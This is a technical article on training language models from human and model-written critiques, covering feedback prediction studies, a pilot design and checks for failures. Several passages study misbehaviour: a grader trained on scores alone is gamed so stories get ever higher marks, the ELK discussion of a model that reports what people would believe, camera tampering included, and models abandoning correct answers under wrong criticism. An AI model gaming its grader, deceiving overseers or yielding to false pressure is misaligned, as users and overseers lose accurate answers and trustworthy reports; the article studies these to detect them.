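In one experiment, only half the pairs had human critiques. When the other half received predicted bonuses, the judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques on every pair. When only the critiqued half could earn a bonus, it did worse than a judge trained with no critiques. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse result to inconsistent rewards. Developers who add human critiques to only part of a dataset should therefore check that they reward both parts by the same standard.

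In a small test, the researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini agreed with 24 of these labels when it assessed the critiques directly, and with 42 when it compared their main points with a human critique. A human critique may therefore help a model grade critiques that it can't assess accurately by itself.

In the main experiment, 22 per cent of 164,062 pairs had human critiques. The bonus raised the smaller judge's average on seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8, but the seven scores average 63.4.)

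*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on two other models and found almost no gain over rewarding correct choices. Its own method uses human critiques to train a model that lists the points a good critique should cover. A second model checks the judge's critiques against the list, and the result becomes part of the reward. All the trained judges in this table learned from the same collection of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques.

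| Training of the judge | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the human critiques alone | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewards for correct choices | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Fine-tuning on the critiques is the closest of these methods to feedback prediction, and it made one judge better and the other worse. Training a model to reproduce human critiques does not guarantee an improvement, even with 12,000 of them. EnGRICH's gains depended on extending the critiques to new data. When the researchers applied the lists only to the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4, the same as with no critiques.

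They also trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping all 60,000 pairs in the training set each time. Results improved with more human critiques, and even a small number helped. This design is better than LaFFi's because adding human critiques doesn't remove any other training data.

These scores measure judging, but the better judge also helped another model write better answers. When EnGRICH's judge supplied the rewards for training that model, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 84.8 to 87.1 per cent. With rewards from a judge trained only on correct choices, the score fell to 83.7 per cent.

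In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) estimated how many critiques an expert would have to write. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using Claude Opus 4.1 in place of the expert. A second copy of Qwen learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then graded the stories during reinforcement learning. At intervals, the expert critiqued new stories and the researchers updated the grader. Direct expert grading took about 150,000 assessments, and the researchers measured how much of the resulting improvement each method recovered.

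| How the grader learned from the expert | Expert assessments, approximately | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Written grading guidelines in its prompt | 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smallest setting | 7,500 | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest setting | 50,000 | 100% |

The grader needed the written feedback. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest setting, failed within 200 steps of each update, giving the stories higher and higher marks while the expert's opinion of them fell. A grader trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both.

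Even 7,500 assessments, at half an hour each, would take a person 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A human expert would also get tired and change standards more than Claude did. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. In a second task, writing plans for alignment experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole improvement with a tenth of the assessments. But grading guidelines recovered about 35 per cent of it, no better than the 39 per cent recovered by a grader that had received no expert feedback. This suggests that a little expert advice may add nothing when the grader is already capable.

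### Learning from users' reactions

Users correct and complain about answers without being paid. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether these reactions contain information that a model lacks. The researchers took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without the user's message. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the message and 70 per cent without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53 per cent with the message and 26 per cent without it.

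A model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence is stronger for a second dataset, in which the researchers inserted known errors into good answers and simulated the complaints. Agreement there was 0.81, and feedback raised Qwen's success rate from 43 to 78 per cent. The experiment tested revision rather than training, but it shows that the messages were informative.

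Model judges often failed to detect the benefit. In real conversations where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, and 54 per cent when Qwen had. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that human feedback was useless even though it was correcting the errors that models miss.

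Not every reaction should change a model's general behaviour. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next user may still want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that about 48 per cent of the complaints and corrections applied to everyone who might ask the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the contents of each message before training. Corrections needed in any good answer change the model's default behaviour. Preferences that suit only some situations train a separate component, which decides when to apply them. Unrelated requests and unclear remarks have no effect. For feedback prediction, the simplest version of this idea is to leave out messages that depend on facts about the user that the model can't see.

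*Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) explains another limitation of logged reactions. Each reaction is to the answer the user saw, so if a developer changes the model and it gives a different answer, the log doesn't contain the user's reaction to the new one. Predicting the reaction to the original answer avoids this problem because the conversation, answer and reaction all stay fixed. Developers can test these predictions on old conversations without showing each new version of the model to users.

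Zhao and Jiang did this for a sales assistant at ByteDance by revising written instructions rather than training the model's weights. The instructions described how to predict whether the user's problem had been resolved. A second model edited them, and the system kept only the edits that made predictions more accurate. With the final instructions, the model predicted correctly more than 75 per cent of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would be right half the time. The instructions included sensible rules, for instance that "OK" may only mean the user has read the message. The paper does not test whether these rules led to better answers. It also excludes users who left without reacting, some of whom were probably dissatisfied.

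*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) is closer to LaFFi because it trains an assistant to predict the text of the user's reply. The assistant writes a draft, predicts the reply, and can revise the draft before showing it. Only the final draft gets an actual reply, so a simulated user replies to the earlier drafts. These simulated replies are only as realistic as the model writing them can make them. Developers using this approach with real users should measure prediction accuracy separately on simulated and real replies.

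### A pilot that varies the two counts separately

The studies disagree too much to safely recommend any fixed share of human-written feedback. A team can run a small pilot to find a suitable share for its particular task. LaFFi and the earlier experiment with Falcon-40B-Instruct each used only about 1,000 critiques, so a pilot of that size is realistic.

1. Collect 1,200 answers from the model, with a reasonable balance of right and wrong ones.
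2. Have people write critiques of 400 answers and a model write critiques of the other 800. No question then appears twice.
3. Train the model on every combination of 0, 200 or 400 human critiques and 0, 400 or 800 model critiques. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones.
4. Give every combination the same chance to learn, by choosing the number of training steps on a validation set. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the smallest sets would get the fewest updates.
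5. Repeat each run at least three times, and test the models on new questions with known answers or with human evaluators.

Suppose the pilot gives these F1 scores. The numbers are invented.

| | 0 model critiques | 400 model critiques | 800 model critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 human critiques | 12 | 30 | 33 |
| 200 human critiques | 35 | 41 | 42 |
| 400 human critiques | 44 | 46 | 46 |

Each row shows the effect of adding model critiques without removing human ones. LaFFi's test of shares could not show this. With 200 human critiques, the first 400 model critiques add 6 points and the next 400 add 1. Adding another 200 human critiques instead of the next 400 model critiques would add 5. If the scores fell from left to right, the model critiques would be harmful, and the developer should improve the critic or have people check its critiques before using more of them.

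Repeated runs matter because these differences are small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. The 1-point gain from the second 400 model critiques would be too small to distinguish from chance.

Using the table to make a decision requires prices. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about five minutes to explain a judgment, which would cost 75 cents at the $9 an hour that SQuAD's creators paid. If a model critique costs 1 cent, 400 of them cost $4 and 200 human critiques cost $150. The first 400 model critiques are clearly worth buying here. The remaining decision is whether to spend $150 on human critiques to gain 5 points.

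The pilot would be more useful if it also had people correct 200 of the model's drafts, as in LaFFi, and compared the results and time taken with those for critiques of the same answers written from scratch. If the corrected drafts work as well and take a third of the time, the same budget covers three times as many answers. The pilot should also record how many drafts people leave unchanged, because if they leave nearly all of them unchanged, checking a random sample will be enough.

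The other test is to spend the same money on correct answers. The $150 that buys 200 human critiques would buy 2,500 answers at SQuAD's price of 6 cents each, so the critiques are worth buying only if training on them works better than plain SFT on those answers. For short factual questions like the one about Beyoncé, plain SFT may well work better.

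## Checking the trained model for failures

A single accuracy score can hide serious problems. After training on critiques, a model may give every answer the same critique, repeat its annotators' mistakes, or write good critiques but poor answers. A small improvement may also be due to chance.

### Collapse after repeated training

Further rounds of training can ruin a model that has just reached nearly perfect accuracy. This happened when Li, Miller and colleagues repeatedly retrained a bAbI network on feedback about its latest answers. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy after each round, with and without the remedies they tried.

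| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback prediction | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| With balanced replies | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| With 25% random answers | 96 | 88 | 94 | 26 | 64 | 99 |
| With 50% random answers | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| With rewarded answers | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

After the third round, the simulated teacher's only replies were six phrases of praise, picked at random. A network can reach the lowest possible average loss on such replies, ln 6 or 1.79, without using the story, so the loss no longer favoured correct answers. The network collapsed and made many mistakes, so the teacher criticised it again, and the next round of training repaired it.

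The researchers repeated the test on a version of the task that differed only in how often correct answers earned a reward. Feedback prediction does not use rewards, so this was in effect a second run. Accuracy collapsed sooner this time, with values of 100, 19, 86, 30, 99 and 22 per cent. Balancing kept accuracy at 96 per cent or above. Random answers at a rate of 25 per cent, which had failed in the first run, kept it at 88 per cent or above.

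A developer can check whether the model still judges answers by showing it each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. If it gives both answers, such as "Forbes" and "Billboard", the same critique on most questions, it has stopped judging them. This check is better than testing only after the third round, when the result of 100 per cent would not have revealed a problem. Tracking the share of praise in each new batch of feedback would reveal the problem earlier.

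Balancing the training data is the most practical remedy. Li, Miller and colleagues first picked a reply at random, then picked a story that had received it, drawing on all earlier rounds. Real critiques vary too much to balance individually, but developers can group them by verdict or type of error and balance the groups. Random answers are a poor choice for a deployed system because users would receive deliberate mistakes. LaFFi collects critiques only once, so it can't oscillate, but one badly unbalanced collection could do similar damage.

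A model that supplies feedback can also become less accurate as training proceeds. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes changes and another predicts how well they will work. At step 16 of training, a fixed predictor correctly predicted whether a proposal was above or below its group's average 78 per cent of the time. By step 128 its accuracy had fallen to 43 per cent, and more than half of the proposals it favoured were below average. With periodic recalibration on real results, accuracy was still 62 per cent at step 128. Developers who reuse a critic over several rounds should therefore recheck it on the latest answers each time.

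### Learning the annotators' mistakes

Feedback prediction trains a model to write what annotators write, including their errors. Suppose that, for a particular question and answer, annotators write critique c with probability q(c), and the model gives it probability p(c). The average loss is

−Σ q(c) log p(c) = −Σ q(c) log q(c) + Σ q(c) log [q(c)/p(c)].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the annotators' distribution of critiques.

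Suppose the model correctly answers "Forbes", but 20 per cent of critiques reject that answer. If every critique is either "Correct" or "Incorrect", the average loss is as follows.

| Model's probability of "Incorrect" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

A model that almost always accepts the correct answer has nearly twice the loss of one that copies the annotators' error rate.

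The harm depends on how the annotators' mistakes are distributed. If annotators reject 20 per cent of correct answers at random, "Correct" is still the most probable critique of each one, and a model that always picks the most probable critique will accept them all. But suppose they reject the correct answers that don't match the reference word for word, such as "Forbes magazine", and these make up 20 per cent of correct answers. The error rate is the same, but the model learns to reject all of these answers with confidence, and more data from the same annotators would make it more confident.

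Random mistakes still make critiques less useful. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the critic misjudges 20 per cent of each, a verdict carries 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, so a thousand verdicts carry about as much information as 280 error-free ones.

Models don't always repeat mistakes as often as the theory predicts. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) trained models on sequences of annotation actions in which 9.2 per cent of placements were mistakes that the annotator then undid. When the models annotated on their own, they made such mistakes only 1.0 per cent of the time. Systematic errors in critiques may not become less frequent in the same way, because the mistakes in this training data were rare and the data included their corrections.

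*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to separate labelling errors caused by ambiguous items, by an annotator's consistent tendencies, and by an annotator's inconsistency. To apply this to critiques, a developer could have several people assess the same 100 answers, then ask each of them to repeat some assessments later. LaFFi divided its answers among six annotators, so its data can't distinguish a strict annotator from one who received a difficult set of answers. Finding a mistake that every annotator makes requires an expert check, because overlapping assessments won't expose it.

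Reading the critiques can also reveal failures. Wang, Yue and Chen describe a correct solution to a problem about random points on a high-dimensional sphere. GPT-4o's critique described the solution as on the right track and gave much the same explanation in other words, but concluded that the solution was wrong. Searching for critiques whose verdicts contradict their reasons could find many such cases.

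Correcting the data is the best remedy. Where that is too expensive, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing the evaluator in the training input, then describing an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. For critiques, the developer might describe the training annotator as someone who accepts only exact matches with the reference. This method can correct only biases the developer knows about and can describe.

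### What is true and what an annotator will say

A model can predict a critique by judging the answer or by predicting what an annotator would conclude. Both methods give the same critique whenever the annotator is right.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine, and the model's internal state might contain information about the tampering that a person watching the video couldn't see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* distinguishes a "direct translator", which reports what the internal state contains, from a "human simulator", which works out what a person would say. It also shows that rewarding answers that are harder to predict from the visible evidence can fail as a remedy, because a human simulator could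 earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers.

Feedback prediction favours the human simulator, which has the same loss as the alternative where annotators are right and a lower loss where they are consistently wrong. This hardly matters for the Beyoncé question, since anyone can check one sentence, but it matters much more for a long proof or a report on documents the annotator has no time to read.

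*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to give false answers in certain contexts, and found that their internal representations of the truth persisted in those contexts. A model that copies annotators' mistaken critiques might therefore still answer correctly, but developers need to test this.

The test requires a few hundred answers on which the annotators' usual verdict differs from an expert's, including correct answers in unusual wording and wrong answers that look convincing. If training raises the model's agreement with the annotators and lowers its agreement with the experts, the model is learning the annotators' mistakes.

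### Accepting wrong feedback

A model may also give up a correct answer when someone wrongly criticises it. The best recent measurements come from Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions, then replied to each of its answers in several ways, whether or not the answer was right. One reply, a neutral request to review the answer, served as the control, because models change some answers when simply asked to look again.

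When told that it was wrong, the model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 3 to 6 per cent after the neutral request. It corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong answers. Suppose a model has 410 of 1,000 answers right, abandons 30 per cent of those and corrects 6 per cent of the others. It loses 123 correct answers, gains 35 and ends with 322.

After the first of three training stages, telling the model it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points relative to the neutral request. After the third stage, it lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, even though the model had become more accurate. Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is less certain that the drop grows with training than that it occurs.

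This model learned from worked solutions and its own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback prediction causes the problem. Tayal and colleagues warn about models trained to act on critiques, whereas feedback prediction by itself trains models only to write them. The combined method of Song and colleagues includes revisions, but mostly of wrong answers, so the model gets little practice in keeping a right answer.

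A model may abandon a correct answer when a critique wrongly faults it. A simple remedy is to continue some training exchanges after correct answers, include mistaken critiques, and reward the model for keeping its answer. Developers can test for this weakness with Aneesh and colleagues' method, reporting separately how many right answers the model abandons and how many wrong ones it corrects.

### Good critiques without better answers

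The feedback-prediction loss doesn't measure answer quality, and it measures critique quality poorly because much of a critique is standard wording that any trained model can predict.

To measure critique accuracy, developers should give the model one right and one wrong answer to each of several hundred new questions and compare its verdicts with the truth. If 80 per cent of the answers were wrong instead of half, a model that always wrote "Incorrect" would score 80 per cent instead of 50. *The Memory Trap* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for feedback on mathematics, which counts only the final position, so a reply that approves a wrong solution is a miss even if it suggests small improvements. The paper also tests feedback on sound arguments to detect false alarms. A person should check the reasons in a sample, because a correct verdict can rest on a false reason.

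Critique Fine-Tuning produced both kinds of error on one question about how many pairs someone can make from four bowls and four glasses. In one attempt, the model incorrectly answered 1 and approved its answer. In another, it gave the correct answer, 16, then rejected it while stating that the calculation was right.

Answer accuracy needs a separate test from critique accuracy, using the prompt users will see, without a critique. Comparing the two scores on each question is more informative than comparing averages. In this invented example, a critique counts as right only if the model judges both answers to the question correctly.

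| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques right | 520 | 280 |
| Critiques wrong | 60 | 140 |

Critique accuracy is 80 per cent and answer accuracy is 58 per cent. On 280 questions, the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one but doesn't give the right one itself. If training mainly increases the number of such questions, the critiques have taught the model to judge answers, but that skill isn't transferring to its own answers. In that case, adding rewards for answers, as Song and colleagues do, is more promising than collecting more critiques.

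Some answers scored as wrong may be correct but in the wrong format. After LaFFi training, a model might reply to the Beyoncé question with "The predicted answer is incorrect. The correct answer is Forbes." This reply would get an exact-match score of 0. Its official SQuAD F1 would be only 0.22, because only one of its eight words matches, not counting "the".

Such replies are easy to find because critiques use standard phrases. Those in Critique Fine-Tuning end with a line that concludes "right" or "wrong", and those in LaFFi refer to "the predicted answer". Developers can count these phrases in the model's answers before and after training, and check whether the answers have become longer. They should then extract the final answer from each reply and score it again. If accuracy recovers, better worked examples or some ordinary question-and-answer records may fix the problem. If it doesn't,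 the answers themselves have got worse.

### Differences that are only noise

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and Wang, Yue and Chen's best model got 20 per cent of them right, or six. The standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 30) = 0.073,

or about 7 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 37 per cent. Wang, Yue and Chen themselves warn that chance heavily affects this score. The version of SimpleRL trained only with reinforcement learning scored 33.3 per cent, and even that 13-point lead is only slightly larger than its standard error of 11 points. To bring the standard error on a score of 20 per cent down to 1 point, a test would need 1,600 questions.

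Asking each question many times reduces the uncertainty in a model's score less than it seems to. Song and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME question, which removes most of the luck in individual attempts. But if a model always solves six of the 30 questions and never solves the other 24, the standard error is still 7 points, because the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test.

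Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions where their results differ matter. The model trained on critiques answered six AIME questions correctly, and the model trained on GPT-4o's solutions answered four. Suppose their results differed on six questions, with the critique-trained model solving four of them and the other model solving two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 69 per cent of the time.

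As with LaFFi's single runs, a large test set doesn't remove the differences between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, the standard error of an average over R runs on N questions is approximately

√(s²/R + p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the accuracy. With LaFFi's 11,873 questions, an accuracy of 50 per cent and s equal to 2 points, one run has a standard error of 2.1 points. Five runs reduce it to 1.0. Doubling the number of questions for a single run would hardly change it.

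Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) set a better example in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. They trained each model three times and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. Three runs are a minimum. If three runs score 54, 56 and 58 per cent, the interval for the average is 56 plus or minus 5 points. Five runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to plus or minus about 2.5 points.

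### A plan for matched comparisons

Researchers can reproduce an improvement and still be wrong about what caused it. The plan below builds on the extra runs suggested for LaFFi. Each run trains a copy of the same model on the same questions, and only the input and the target change between runs.

| Run | Input | Target | Meaning if it matches the full critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full critique | Passage, question, "Billboard" | Incorrect. The passage attributes the report to Forbes and never mentions Billboard. The correct answer is Forbes. | – |
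| Correct answer only | Passage, question | Forbes | Plain SFT is enough |
| Verdict only | Passage, question, "Billboard" | Incorrect. | Reasons and corrections add nothing |
| Shuffled critique | Passage, question, "Billboard" | Incorrect. The passage dates the battle to 1066 and never mentions 1067. The correct answer is 1066. | The content doesn't matter |
| Same teacher | Passage, question | Forbes. The passage attributes the report to Forbes. | The gain comes from the teacher's knowledge |
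| Same teacher, equal length | Passage, question | Forbes reported in November that Beyoncé was the top-earning woman in music, so the answer is Forbes. | Longer explanations work as well as criticism |

Whoever writes the critiques should also write the explained answers in the last two runs. Critique Fine-Tuning has close versions of both controls, but LaFFi has neither. Song and colleagues tested verdicts with their other methods but not with feedback prediction.

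The run with shuffled critiques is the most important one for Qwen models, because their scores can rise even with random rewards. The shuffling should assign critiques of wrong answers only to other wrong answers, and critiques of right answers only to other right ones. The verdicts then stay correct, and only the reasons and corrections are false. Song and colleagues observe that their multi-turn objective would still be well defined if uninformative text replaced the feedback. So would the feedback-prediction loss, so a fall in that loss doesn't show that the critiques are useful.

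*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares a plain verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, and a step-by-step critique as guides for revision. A program can write the second kind, so before paying for full critiques, a developer should do one more run with it to check that the critiques work better.

Every run should use the same number of training examples and, as in the pilot, have its own settings chosen on a validation set. Methods that generate answers during training should also generate the same amount. For this reason, Cook and colleagues gave their single-answer baseline four times as many attempts per question. The results should include answer accuracy, critique accuracy and the share of answers written as critiques. For SQuAD 2.0, they should also include the score of a program that always abstains.

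Five runs for each of six kinds of training would take 240 GPU hours if each run needed 8, as Critique Fine-Tuning did. That is about a fifth of the GPU time for one SimpleRL model. With five comparisons against the full critique, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold could be as high as 23 per cent, so the developer should choose the main comparison before seeing any results. If the claim is that criticism teaches more than explanation, the main comparison should be between the full critique and explained answers of equal length from the same teacher.
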